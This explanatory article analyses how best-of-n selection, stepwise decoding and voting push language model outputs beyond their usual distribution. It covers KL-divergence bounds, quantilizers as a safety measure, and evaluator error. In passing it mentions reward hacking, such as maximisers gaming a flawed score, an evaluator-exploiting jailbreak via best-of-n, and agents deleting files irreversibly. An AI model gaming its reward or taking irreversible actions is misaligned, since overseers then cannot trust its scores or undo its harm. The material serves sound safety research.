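# One-round selection and sequential search: how far each can take an AI model beyond its usual outputs

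## What does it mean to leave a policy's support?

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes, for every token in a fixed vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Tokens are words, parts of words, and punctuation marks. To write an answer, the software around the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until it draws a token that marks the end. Because the draws are random, the same question can get different answers.

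Developers exploit that variety by collecting many answers and keeping the best one, or by steering an answer while the model is still generating it. Both methods can produce better work than the model usually does, without changing the model. Researchers disagree about how far beyond the model's usual output such methods can go, and the disagreement depends on a concept from probability theory, the support of a distribution.

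### How the probabilities multiply

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of learning from rewards. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each output or action in each situation. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats a language model as a policy that maps a prompt to a probability distribution over complete responses. The base policy is the model as it samples before any selection or search. A trajectory is a whole sequence of steps, such as all the tokens of an answer or all the actions of an agent (a model that works on a task by issuing commands and reading the results).

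The probability of a whole answer is a product with one factor for each token:

P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × P(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1–2) × …

A product of many numbers below one shrinks quickly, even if each is close to one. If every token has a probability of 99%, a sequence of 100 tokens has a probability of about 37%, and a sequence of 1,000 tokens about 1 in 23,000.

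Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, found a real case of a text that is unlikely as a whole even though its individual tokens are likely. They fed an excerpt from *Alice in Wonderland* to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and recorded the probability it gave to each actual next token. The average was around 99%, so the model had memorised the passage. Yet text sampled from the model should diverge from the book after only about 100 tokens, and they judge it practically impossible to get a verbatim copy of the whole excerpt by sampling.

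Every long answer is improbable as an exact string. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) estimates a model's branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step. Training a model to be a helpful assistant cuts this number by a factor of two to five overall, and at the start of an answer it can fall from 12 to 1.2. But even a branching factor of 1.2, kept up for 500 tokens, leaves nearly 4 × 10³⁹ plausible answers. Since nearly every long answer has a tiny probability, it is more useful to ask how probable a whole class of outputs is, such as all programs that pass a given set of tests. The probability of the class is the sum of the probabilities of its members.

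### Why almost nothing has probability zero

*Top-b* (2026) uses the textbook definition of a distribution's support, which is the set of outcomes with non-zero probability. By that definition, a language model's support includes almost every possible output. The model's last stage, the softmax function, raises *e* to each token's score and divides by the total, so any token with a finite score gets a non-zero probability. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) links the occasional nonsensical word in sampled text to the probability that softmax leaves on unlikely tokens.

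Training also discourages zero probabilities. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) explain in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* that the training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. That penalty grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so a model does better by leaving a little probability on every word. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its words' probabilities, which are all positive, so even a page of random punctuation has some probability as a reply to any prompt.

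Developers often cut off the tail of the distribution before sampling, which gives some tokens a probability of exactly zero. Top-k sampling keeps only the k likeliest tokens at each step; top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. After the words "My name", the older model GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96, so top-p sampling at 0.95 excludes "was". Such cutoffs are still in use. According to vLLM's guide to running the model, *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, DeepSeek recommends a top-p of 0.95 for agent work with the current release and 1.0, meaning no cut, for everything else. In *Inconsistent parameters recommendation*, PhilippeEiffel quotes a setting from the model card for Alibaba's Qwen3.6 that allows at most 20 candidate tokens per step.

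Because of rounding, the sampling function in JAX, a numerical library for machine learning, by default gives biased results for events with a probability below about one in ten million. A more precise mode lowers that limit to about one in 100 trillion but takes roughly twice as much computation.

When truncation keeps only the 20 likeliest tokens, a sequence can fall outside the support just because it needed the 21st likeliest token at some step. A procedure that only picks among tokens the model has sampled ends with a sequence in which every token had a probability above zero when the sampler drew it. For a fixed prompt, such a procedure therefore cannot leave the support in the literal sense, however many times it selects. If the prompt changes along the way, a token that was cut under the old prompt may survive under the new one.

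The dispute is about a policy's effective support, the outputs likely to appear within a realistic number of samples. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, observe that many correct answers are so improbable that they are "effectively invisible under finite sampling". If one sample succeeds with probability s, then n independent samples contain at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. For s = 1/1,000, that is 1% with ten samples and 63% with a thousand. When s is far below 1/n, the n samples rarely include a success.

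A model's effective support therefore grows with the number of samples drawn, and a claim that some output lies outside it means little without that number. On a puzzle about counting legs, the 1.5-billion-parameter base model that Wu and colleagues tested solved 4% of the questions with one attempt each and 40% with 1,024. For some other puzzles, they drew as many as 16,384 samples per question.

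### Measuring the distance: coverage and KL divergence

Suppose a prompt asks for a program that merges overlapping meetings in a list. We can sort all possible replies into two outcomes, those that pass the tests and those that fail, and assume the base policy passes 1% of the time.

Coverage measures how much probability the base policy gives to the outputs we want. Huang, Jiang and colleagues express it as the expected number of samples until a best possible answer appears, averaged over prompts, so a smaller number means better coverage. For this single prompt, the number is 1/0.01 = 100.

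KL divergence compares two whole distributions. For each outcome, take the probability under the new policy, divide it by the probability under the base policy, and take the logarithm; then average these logarithms, weighting each outcome by how often the new policy produces it. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and with logarithms to base two it is the bit. A new policy that passes half the time has a divergence from the base policy of

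0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99) ≈ 1.6 nats.

If the base policy passes once in 100 attempts, a policy that always passes has a divergence from it of ln(100), about 4.6 nats or 6.6 bits. If the base policy passed only once in 10¹³ attempts, the divergence would be about 30 nats. If the base policy never passed, the policy that always passes would have left its support in the literal sense, and the divergence would be infinite.

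KL divergence is an average, so it can hide rare but large departures from the base policy. A policy might behave like the base policy 99% of the time and, in the remaining 1%, produce something the base policy would produce once in 10¹³ attempts. Its divergence would be only about a quarter of a nat, so the two policies would seem close to anyone who looked at that figure alone.

The average can also mislead in the opposite direction. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) considers a model that has to match a source with two outcomes, one of them rare. If the rare outcome is missing from the training data, the best-fitting model gives it probability zero, and the divergence of the source from the model is infinite. Yet if that outcome occurs once in a thousand cases, the model still reproduces the other 999.

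Chen and colleagues prefer to measure the tail directly with a coverage profile, the share of the target's outputs that are at least N times more likely under the target than under the model. In a graph-reasoning experiment, the KL divergence between the data and the trained model grew in proportion to sequence length, but the coverage profile at the end of training did not depend on length. A large divergence on a long text is therefore weak evidence that the model is too unlikely to produce the outputs one wants.

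### Four ways to write one program

The meeting program can also show how the main procedures differ. All of them need an evaluator to score the candidates, such as a test suite, a proof checker, a person, or a second model that predicts people's ratings. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) distinguish an answer's true quality from the score an imperfect evaluator gives it. The gap between the two causes much of the trouble with selection.

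Best-of-n is the simplest method. The developer draws, say, 50 programs independently, runs the tests on each, and keeps the highest-scoring one. The evaluator scores only finished programs. How well this can work depends on coverage, because with a reliable evaluator the method fails only if none of the 50 programs is good.

In stepwise selection, the evaluator chooses earlier and more often. The model proposes five versions of the first function, the evaluator picks one, the model proposes five continuations of it, and so on until the program is complete. An evaluator that judges unfinished work like this is called a process verifier. Its job is harder because a test suite generally cannot run half a program, so the score is often another model's prediction of how the finished program will turn out.

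Some versions keep several partial texts at once. The method in *Entropy-informed Decoding* (2026) opens more branches where the model's next-token probabilities are more spread out, and keeps the best-scoring partial sequences at each step. It scores them by the model's own log-probability, so this search moves towards more likely text. With a different evaluator, the same procedure can move towards text the model would hardly ever write. Choosing step by step does not by itself move a search away from the base policy, because the direction depends on the evaluator.

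Iterative refinement starts from a complete attempt. For example, if a model's first program fails six of twenty tests, the developer can put the program and the error messages into the prompt, ask for a better version, and repeat this with each result. The model's weights stay the same, but each round samples from a different distribution because the prompt has changed. The final program may therefore be very improbable under the base policy given the original prompt, but quite ordinary given the last prompt in the chain.

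With an agent, the steps are actions. Given a terminal and a folder of code, the model proposes several actions at each point, such as opening a file, editing a line, running the tests or installing a library. The evaluator picks one, the computer carries it out, and the result goes into the prompt for the next choice. Part of the trajectory therefore comes from the computer and not from the policy. Some actions also can't be undone. A search over text can discard a bad branch, losing only computing time, but an agent may be unable to recover a file it has deleted.

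### Improbable, new and harmful

An output can be very unlikely to come from the model, new to everyone, or dangerous, and ordinary examples show that it can have one of these properties without the others. Discussions of search often treat the first as implying the second, and the second as implying the third.

The long excerpt from *Alice in Wonderland* is very improbable as a sample from Llama, but it is harmless and more than 150 years old. The rare successes that Wu and colleagues drew thousands of samples to find were also neither new nor harmful, since they were correct answers to benchmark questions with known solutions.

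Harmful output can be common. If a model leaves the same security hole in one program out of ten, and programmers have known about that hole for decades, it is well within the model's usual outputs and no search is needed to find it. New output can be common too. Nearly every long answer is new in the trivial sense that nobody has written that exact string before. But even a faster way of merging meetings that no one has published might turn up once in twenty samples. Its probability depends on what the model absorbed in training and how it generalises, regardless of whether a human found it first.

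Proving that a procedure reaches improbable outputs does not prove that it reaches new or harmful ones. Claims of novelty and harm each need separate evidence.

### Two readings of the composition argument

According to the composition argument, choices that are each ordinary can add up to an outcome far outside the base distribution. On the optimistic reading, a long search achieves more by combining familiar steps. Because the base policy proposed every step, the result shares its tendencies, and people can check the steps one by one, as they would a long proof. The risks would then stay close to those of the model they already know.

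The same steps also support a pessimistic reading. People learn about a model's safety mostly from single attempts, but a long enough chain of selections reaches results that a single attempt would almost never produce. Because each step looks ordinary, checking steps individually may not flag anything along the way, and the finished trajectory resembles whatever the evaluator rewarded.

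## How much can one round of selection change what a model outputs?

When a developer samples n candidates from a model and selects one, a method called best-of-n, the probability of any given output rises by at most a factor of n. Suppose an output has probability p under the base policy. Best-of-n can return it only if it appears among the n candidates, and the chance of that is at most n × p because each draw produces it with probability p.

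The argument also covers a whole class of outputs, such as all programs that delete the user's files. If the base policy writes such a program once in a billion attempts, best-of-1,000 returns one in at most one in a million runs. An evaluator that gave the top score to every file-deleting program could raise the probability to this limit, but not past it. The limit holds even if the draws aren't independent, as long as each one comes from the base policy with the original prompt.

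Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, worked out the exact probabilities for the case where no two outputs have the same score. Let F be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than a given output, and F⁻ the probability that it scores strictly lower, so that F − F⁻ = p. Best-of-n returns the output when all n draws score no higher than it and at least one of them matches it:

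P(best-of-n returns the output) = Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ

For the top-scoring output, F is 1, so the formula reduces to the chance of at least one success in n samples. The same calculation applies to the passing programs as a group in the meeting example. With a 1% pass rate, best-of-50 succeeds about 40% of the time, compared with a limit of 50%.

There is no such limit on how much rarer selection can make an output. Best-of-16 makes an output from the exact middle of the ranking about 2,000 times rarer, because all fifteen other candidates would have to score below it for it to be selected. Selection can nearly eliminate outputs that the evaluator scores badly, but it makes the best ones only modestly more likely.

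### The same limit in nats

The overall shift is easiest to calculate when no single output is likely enough to turn up twice. Give each output a rank u between 0 (worst) and 1 (best), so that the ranks of single draws spread evenly over that range. Best-of-n makes rank u n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over the selected outputs. Since log u averages −1/n among them, we get

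KL = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Another common measure is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the selected output outscores a fresh single sample, with ties counting half. Beirami and colleagues prove that the win rate of best-of-n can't exceed n/(n + 1). Intuitively, best-of-n has n of the n + 1 draws being compared.

| n | Largest increase in any output's probability | KL divergence, at most (nats) | Win rate, at most |
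|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 times | 0.6 | 80% |
| 16 | 16 times | 1.8 | 94% |
| 64 | 64 times | 3.2 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 times | 5.9 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 60,000 times | 10.0 | 99.998% |

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* presents the KL formula as exact for distributions without point masses, where no single outcome has positive probability. Language models don't meet that condition, but papers on them commonly used the formula as an equality. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. Selection can at most return the better output every time, however many samples the developer draws, so the divergence can't exceed log 2, or about 0.7 nats. The formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and keeps growing with n.

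The formula is nearly exact when n² times the probability of the most likely output is far below one, which is common for long answers. It overestimates the change when the model often repeats the same answer. With Google's Gemma 9B and prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", it already overestimated the change at around 20 samples.

Another of their examples has five possible outputs. The best has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the other four are equally likely. The divergence levels off at about 1.4 nats once best-of-n reliably finds the second-best output, then starts to climb again as n approaches 10,000 and the best output begins to appear. A developer who stopped at n = 500 would see a policy that seemed to have settled, and would have little warning that further sampling could produce a better output.

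The true divergence is never larger than the formula gives, so the correction helps the optimistic case. But an average can hide rare disasters, and for those the relevant number is the factor of n. A 1,000-fold increase matters a great deal for an event with a base probability of 10⁻⁴ but hardly at all for one at 10⁻¹². Beirami and colleagues suggest that the bound could help a company guarantee that its deployed policy stays near a safe one. They also warn that best-of-n with a hostile scoring function is an effective way to jailbreak a model (get output its developers tried to prevent).

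### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed an agent called a quantilizer around the same kind of limit. Taylor started from the worry that an agent told to make money on the stock market would pursue that goal even if doing so caused a crash. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

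A 0.1-quantilizer drops the bottom 90% of the distribution and spreads that probability over what remains, so each surviving action becomes ten times as likely. In general no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a short proof that also covers the action on the boundary, which gets only part of the increase. Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which can be any number from zero up. Writing P for the trusted distribution and Q for the quantilizer,

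expected cost = Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ Σ (P(a)/q) × c(a) = (1/q) × expected cost under P.

Suppose the trusted distribution causes a $1 million loss once in a million tasks, an expected cost of $1 per task. A 0.01-quantilizer then has an expected cost of at most $100 per task, even if every action that causes the loss ranks in its top 1%, and nobody needs to know in advance which actions those are. Among all policies that keep expected cost within 100 times the trusted distribution's for every possible cost function, the quantilizer has the highest expected utility, because it gives the best actions as much probability as that limit allows.

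A quantilizer with q = 1/n and best-of-n can each raise an output's probability by at most a factor of n, so the quantilizer's cost bound also applies to best-of-n, whose expected cost is at most n times the base policy's. They distribute the increase differently. A quantilizer with q = 1/16 always returns an output from the top sixteenth of the base distribution, while best-of-16 misses it about 36% of the time because none of its candidates falls there. Best-of-16 departs less from the base policy on average, with a KL divergence of 1.8 nats against the quantilizer's 2.8. A developer can make a language model act as a quantilizer by drawing answers until one reaches a fixed score. If a share w of answers reaches that score, this takes 1/w draws on average and gives q = w.

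The guarantee depends on how good the trusted distribution is, and it covers only a single choice; MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. It also requires that the effects the utility function leaves out can only be harmful or neutral. If people's ordinary actions often do great unmeasured harm and equally great unmeasured good, the two may cancel in the trusted distribution, and selection might keep the harm while losing the good. Carey proves that when unmeasured effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only plain imitation of the demonstrations has any guarantee.

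Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward when the real goal was to stay up and travel far. Carey trained the quantilizers to imitate the top fraction of human-played episodes, and compared them with agents that imitated all the episodes and agents that maximised the flawed score by reinforcement learning. The maximisers gamed the score on every task; the robot leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers did better than the maximisers on all three tasks. However, they clearly beat plain imitation only on the robot task, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than it on the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. Carey points out that the trained agents only approximate a true quantilizer, so these results are better evidence of how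 hard it is to build one than of whether the theorem holds.

### When the evaluator is wrong

A limit on how much the probabilities change is useful for safety, but a developer can't use it to judge whether the selected outputs are good. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang and colleagues prove that the quality of the selected outputs depends on coverage and on the evaluator's error. They compare the selected output with a target policy that the developer would like to match. Their coverage number C is the ratio of an output's probability under the target to its probability under the base policy, averaged over the target's outputs. For the meeting program, C is again 100 if the target draws only from the passing programs. The evaluator's error ε² is the average squared gap between score and true quality on outputs from the base policy.

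Whatever method the developer uses to pick an output from samples and scores, there are cases where its quality falls short of the target by at least

¼ × √(C × ε²).

With C = 100 and a typical error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, that is 0.125. Drawing more samples doesn't help. An evaluator can be accurate on the base policy's usual outputs and still be badly wrong about the 1% the developer is looking for, because mistakes on so few outputs barely change its average error.

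Best-of-n can also amplify the evaluator's errors. Because it makes no output more than n times as likely, the average squared error on selected outputs is at most n × ε², where ε² is the average squared error on ordinary samples. The error can come close to this limit because selection favours outputs that the evaluator overrates. If the typical error on ordinary samples is 0.05, the error on selected outputs could be as large as 0.5 at n = 100 and could span the whole scale at n = 400.

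Huang and colleagues' guarantee for best-of-n accordingly has two terms. One shrinks roughly as C/n, because more samples make it likelier that a good output is among them. The other grows as √(n × ε²). The best n lies where they balance, at roughly (C/ε)^(2/3), and past that threshold the guarantee gets worse. The decline is not just a weakness of the proof, since they also construct cases where the shortfall really does grow at about the rate of the second term. The threshold depends on quantities that a developer usually doesn't know, and it differs from prompt to prompt. (They also propose a more cautious selection rule whose guarantee does not decay as n grows.)

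They looked for the decline on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems. For each problem they generated 20,000 answers and drew subsets from them to imitate different values of n. The evaluators were four reward models, trained to predict how people would rate an answer. With the smallest, OASST (1.4 billion parameters), accuracy rose with n and then fell, while the evaluator's score kept rising.

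With n = 8,192 samples from Microsoft's small model Phi-3-Mini, selection by the OASST reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base policy. Selection by the other three reward models, which have 2, 3 and 7 billion parameters, raised accuracy by 4.1%, 12.1% and 13.1%. Whether selection helped therefore depended on the reward model. Because this comparison uses a single n, it cannot rule out that accuracy also declines with the stronger reward models at some larger n.

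In a theoretical follow-up, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) show that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor when a method is judged by its true win rate and an evaluator by how often it misorders two ordinary outputs. Huang and colleagues had found best-of-n suboptimal for average quality. Sriraman and Block use win rate instead because, they argue, nobody observes a true numerical quality for dialogue or creative writing; people only say which of two answers they prefer.

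The decline at large n still occurs under the new measure, for much the same reason. An evaluator that misorders 1% of ordinary pairs may misorder up to n% of the pairs that involve a selected output, so at n = 50 it could be wrong on half of them. The proposed remedy is to draw N answers and return a random one from the top 1/M of them, with M fixed in advance. As N grows, this approaches a quantilizer with q = 1/M. The developer can then draw more samples without making the selection more vulnerable to the evaluator's errors.

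### Thirty nats of selection

Best-of-n might be safer than other methods simply because heavy optimisation with it takes too much compute. The cap on its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, and OpenAI concludes that it suits small amounts of optimisation. Reinforcement learning has no such cap because it changes the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In the settings OpenAI had studied, such as summarisation, reinforcement learning could reach a divergence of about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples per answer to reach the same divergence.

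Commenters debated what follows from this under an AI Alignment Forum post on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), Buck (2022), *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”*. One of them, davidad, defended filtering finished outputs. Human writing that looks well reasoned tends to be well reasoned, and davidad argued that filtering preserves this correlation while reinforcement learning breaks it. Erik Jenner wondered whether filtering only seems safer because people never filter hard enough to match what reinforcement learning achieves.

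Another participant, LawrenceC, wrote that reinforcement learning finds sentences 30 or more nats from the base distribution "all the time", while best-of-n would need about e³⁰, or 10¹³, samples to do the same, which nobody will ever draw. LawrenceC did not take this as proof that selection is safer, and added that best-of-n with that many samples is "not clearly safe either".

The figure of 30 nats supports the argument only if it measures how much more likely the trained model makes its outputs than the base policy did. In that case, it is three times the distance at which OpenAI had seen quality start to fall. If it only means that the base policy gives a text a probability of e⁻³⁰, it is unremarkable, since nearly every long answer is at least that improbable.

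Jenner replied that equal amounts of optimisation can still have different results. For example, if more persuasive answers also tend to be truer, picking the most persuasive of 1,000 answers will probably yield one that is truer than average. Training could instead make every answer more persuasive without changing how true it is. LawrenceC agreed.

The available experimental evidence was mixed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a fixed reward model in place of human judges, trained a second reward model on its labels, and tracked the first model's score while optimising against the second. Buck pointed out that the relationship between the two scores was similar for best-of-n and reinforcement learning, but LawrenceC noted that reinforcement learning moved considerably further from the base policy to reach the same score on the second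 model. Distance from the base policy, measured in nats, is therefore a poor guide to how badly a method exploits its evaluator, at least when comparing different methods.

LawrenceC's example elsewhere in the thread helps explain the doubt about 10¹³ samples. In it, a million normal sentences are equally likely, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. One adversarial sentence is as likely as each of the others, but the evaluator mistakenly scores it at 100,000. Choosing at random among sentences that score above 99 returns the adversarial one about once in 10,000 times, which is 100 times its base probability, as the quantilizer bound allows. Best-of-1,000 would return it about once in 1,000 times, and best-of-10¹³ practically every time.

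## Why do many small selections add up to more than one large one?

Picking the best of n finished answers makes any one answer at most n times as likely. When a developer selects step by step instead, that limit applies to each step separately, and the limits multiply.

Take an output with T steps. The base policy gives it the probability

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T,

where each factor is the probability of one step given the steps before it. If the developer keeps one of n candidates at each step, each factor rises at most n-fold, so the chance of ending up with this output is at most

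(n × p₁) × (n × p₂) × … × (n × p_T) = nᵀ × p.

Adding steps increases the computation far more slowly than it raises the limit on how much more likely selection can make an output. Choosing among five candidates at each of 20 steps requires generating 100 steps, the same number as in five complete outputs. Best-of-5 on complete outputs can make an output at most five times as likely, while the limit for stepwise selection is 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, times as likely.

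Because KL divergence is an average of logarithms, and the logarithm of a product is a sum, the KL limits add up across steps:

KL ≤ T × (log n − (n − 1)/n).

In this example the limit is 16.2 nats, compared with 0.8 for best-of-5 on complete outputs. Beirami and colleagues proved the limit for a single round and extended it to block-by-block selection in an appendix.

Many small selections also let the evaluator contribute more information. Choosing one candidate out of five conveys at most log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, about what scores well, so twenty such choices can convey up to 46 bits. A single choice would need 95 trillion candidates to convey as much.

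### A hundred coin flips

Suppose a policy writes 100 bits, each a fair coin flip, and the evaluator gives one point for every 1. A random sequence has 50 ones on average.

If the developer draws two candidates for each bit and keeps the better one, the result is a 0 only when both candidates are 0, which happens a quarter of the time. The finished sequence has 75 ones on average. A random sequence has 75 or more only about once in 3.5 million attempts.

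| Procedure | Bits drawn | Ones, on average |
|---|---|---|
| One random sequence | 100 | 50 |
| Best of 2 complete sequences | 200 | 53 |
| Best of 200 complete sequences | 20,000 | 64 |
| Best of 2 at each bit | 200 | 75 |
| Best of 10 at each bit | 1,000 | 99.9 |

Best-of-200 on complete sequences draws a hundred times as many bits as best-of-2 at each bit, but yields 11 fewer ones. To have an even chance of getting a sequence with 75 ones, the developer would have to draw about 2.5 million complete sequences.

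With ten candidates per bit, the procedure returns the sequence of 100 ones about 91% of the time. The base policy writes that sequence about once in 10³⁰ attempts, so sampling complete sequences would not realistically produce it.

The gap also widens as sequences get longer. About one in 2.4 trillion random 200-bit sequences has at least 150 ones. Best-of-2 at each bit still produces 150 ones on average, using 400 bit draws. Doubling the length doubles the number of draws needed for stepwise selection, but finding the same proportion of ones by sampling complete sequences takes hundreds of thousands of times as many samples.

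*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) compares selecting symbol by symbol with selecting among complete blocks, in a general version of this example where the symbols are independent and a sequence's score is the average of its symbols' scores. If a developer knew every probability and score exactly, reweighting single symbols and reweighting complete blocks would give the same trade-off between score and KL divergence. The two methods differ only when the developer has to work from samples. In a long block, good and bad symbols average out, so nearly all candidates get about the same score and there is little to gain from choosing among them.

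According to the paper, real language models don't fit these assumptions. Their tokens depend on one another, and an answer's quality is almost never the average quality of its words.

### What happens with real text

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) applies the same idea to text. Its method, blockwise best-of-K, repeatedly samples K continuations of a fixed length and keeps the one with the highest score from a trained scorer. For the same K, this processes about as many tokens as ordinary best-of-K, but it reaches similar scores with a much smaller K. Beirami and colleagues say K can usually be ten times smaller for a similar trade-off between reward and divergence.

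A tenfold saving is useful but far smaller than the savings in the coin example. The coin evaluator scores each bit exactly, while a trained scorer can only estimate how an unfinished answer will turn out.

Still, the limits on divergence add up in practice. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) tests a method that selects among blocks of 16 tokens and tries to raise the lowest of several scores. With two candidates per block, the KL divergence is at most 2.9 nats and the lowest score averages 0.68. With 16 candidates, the limit is 27.7 nats and the score is 1.27. Both limits match the sum formula for answers of about 15 blocks, since one choice among 16 candidates has a limit of 1.8 nats. Shorter blocks raise the total limit because each answer then contains more choices.

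For a single round of best-of-n to have a limit of 27.7 nats, n would have to be about 3 trillion. A blockwise method has a limit of nearly 30 nats while generating only as many tokens as 16 complete answers. LawrenceC's argument that nobody will ever draw the 10¹³ samples needed to move 30 nats therefore holds only for selection among complete outputs. However, these figures are upper limits, and the paper did not measure how far the selected answers actually moved.

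### Likely steps, unlikely wholes

In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) describe the advantage of stepwise methods in terms of coverage, which compares the base policy with a target policy that the developer would like to sample from. They define two kinds of coverage for each prompt. Sequence-level coverage is the largest ratio of a complete output's probability under the target policy to its probability under the base policy. Action-level coverage is the largest such ratio for any single step, given the steps before it. Huang and colleagues use averages instead of these worst-case ratios.

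For outputs of H steps, the action-level number can be 2 while the sequence-level number is 2ᴴ. In the coin example, a target that always writes ones makes each 1 twice as likely as the base policy does, and the complete sequence 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely.

One sampling method draws complete outputs and accepts or rejects each one so that the accepted outputs follow the target policy. Its running time grows in proportion to sequence-level coverage. The stepwise version accepts or rejects one step at a time. Its running time grows roughly as action-level coverage times H, so it can be exponentially faster.

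In one example, the base policy picks each letter of a string at random from a, b and c, and the target is a random string without any c. A string of 100 letters avoids c about once in 4 × 10¹⁷ attempts. A developer who redraws every c as soon as it appears needs to draw only about 150 letters in total.

The same arithmetic applies to a program of ten functions if the base policy gets each one right 10% of the time, independently of the others. A complete draft is right once in 10 billion attempts. If the developer has separate tests for each function and draws 50 versions of each, 500 in total, the finished program is right about 95% of the time.

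The stepwise guarantee of Rohatgi and colleagues requires exact scores for unfinished outputs. If a policy should produce only passing programs, the score of a half-written program must be proportional to the chance that the base policy would complete it successfully. This score is easy to compute for strings that must avoid c, because a partial string that contains c has no chance of success and all other partial strings of the same length have equal chances. For most real tasks, the score is too hard to compute exactly, and small errors in estimated scores can accumulate over a long output.

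### A million moves without an error

A policy that is very reliable at each step can still be very unlikely to complete a long task. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 (1,048,575) moves. In earlier experiments by other researchers, leading models had solved the puzzle reliably with up to five or six disks, but beyond that their success rate fell to zero.

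The MAKER system uses each model call to work out a single move. The prompt contains a general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position, and the software passes both to the next call. No call includes the long record of earlier moves, which tends to make a model less reliable.

For each move, the software collects independent answers until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. Suppose a single answer is right with probability p, and in the worst case all wrong answers agree with one another. Then the vote picks the right answer with probability

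1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ),

and the chance of an error-free run is this number raised to the power of the number of moves. For a model that gets one move in 1,000 wrong, the formula gives the following chances.

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of an error-free run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 1,000 | about 10⁻⁴⁵⁶ |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

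Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured the error rates of several models on random samples of moves. The rates stayed roughly stable as they added disks. Among the proprietary models, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini made the fewest errors, but the smaller gpt-4.1-mini had by far the lowest projected cost and saved thousands of dollars. An open model, gpt-oss-20B, would have been cheaper still, but its hosting service was less reliable.

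The full run used gpt-4.1-mini with k = 3 and made over a million moves without an error. This setting takes at least three answers per move, so the run needed more than 3.1 million answers. On the order of one in 1,000 short answers was wrong, compared with about one in ten answers longer than about 700 tokens. The software discarded any answer that was too long or in the wrong format.

This mattered because the formula assumes that errors are independent. A few moves were much harder for the model than the rest, for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. When the researchers counted the long and badly formatted answers too, the first two votes on a move were both wrong much more often than they would be if errors were independent.

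If the error rate is one in 1,000, making a move almost certain raises its probability by a factor of only about 1.001. Over a million moves, those factors multiply to 10⁴⁵⁶. MAKER therefore moved very far from the base policy, even though at practically every step it chose the answer the model was already most likely to give. It also needed no separate evaluator, because the model's answers served as the votes. Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one, because if the model usually got a certain move wrong, more votes would make the error more certain.

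The experiment also supports small selections over large ones. If each call had to work out many moves, answers would count as the same vote only if they matched on every move, and long correct answers would be rare. According to the paper's formulas, at one error per 1,000 moves, asking for 1,000 moves per call would roughly double the cost of a reliable run, and asking for 10,000 would raise it more than 10,000-fold. These estimates favor long answers because they assume that the model is no more error-prone in a long answer than in a short one.

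The researchers removed much of the difficulty before the run began. They divided the task into single moves and included in every prompt a strategy that works for any even number of disks. They did this to separate the ability to carry out a plan from the ability to invent one. The solution was improbable for the model but not new, since mathematicians know optimal algorithms for the puzzle and a short program can list every move. A more general version, which lets models divide the task themselves, gave promising results in preliminary tests on multiplying large numbers.

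### Quantilizers that choose repeatedly

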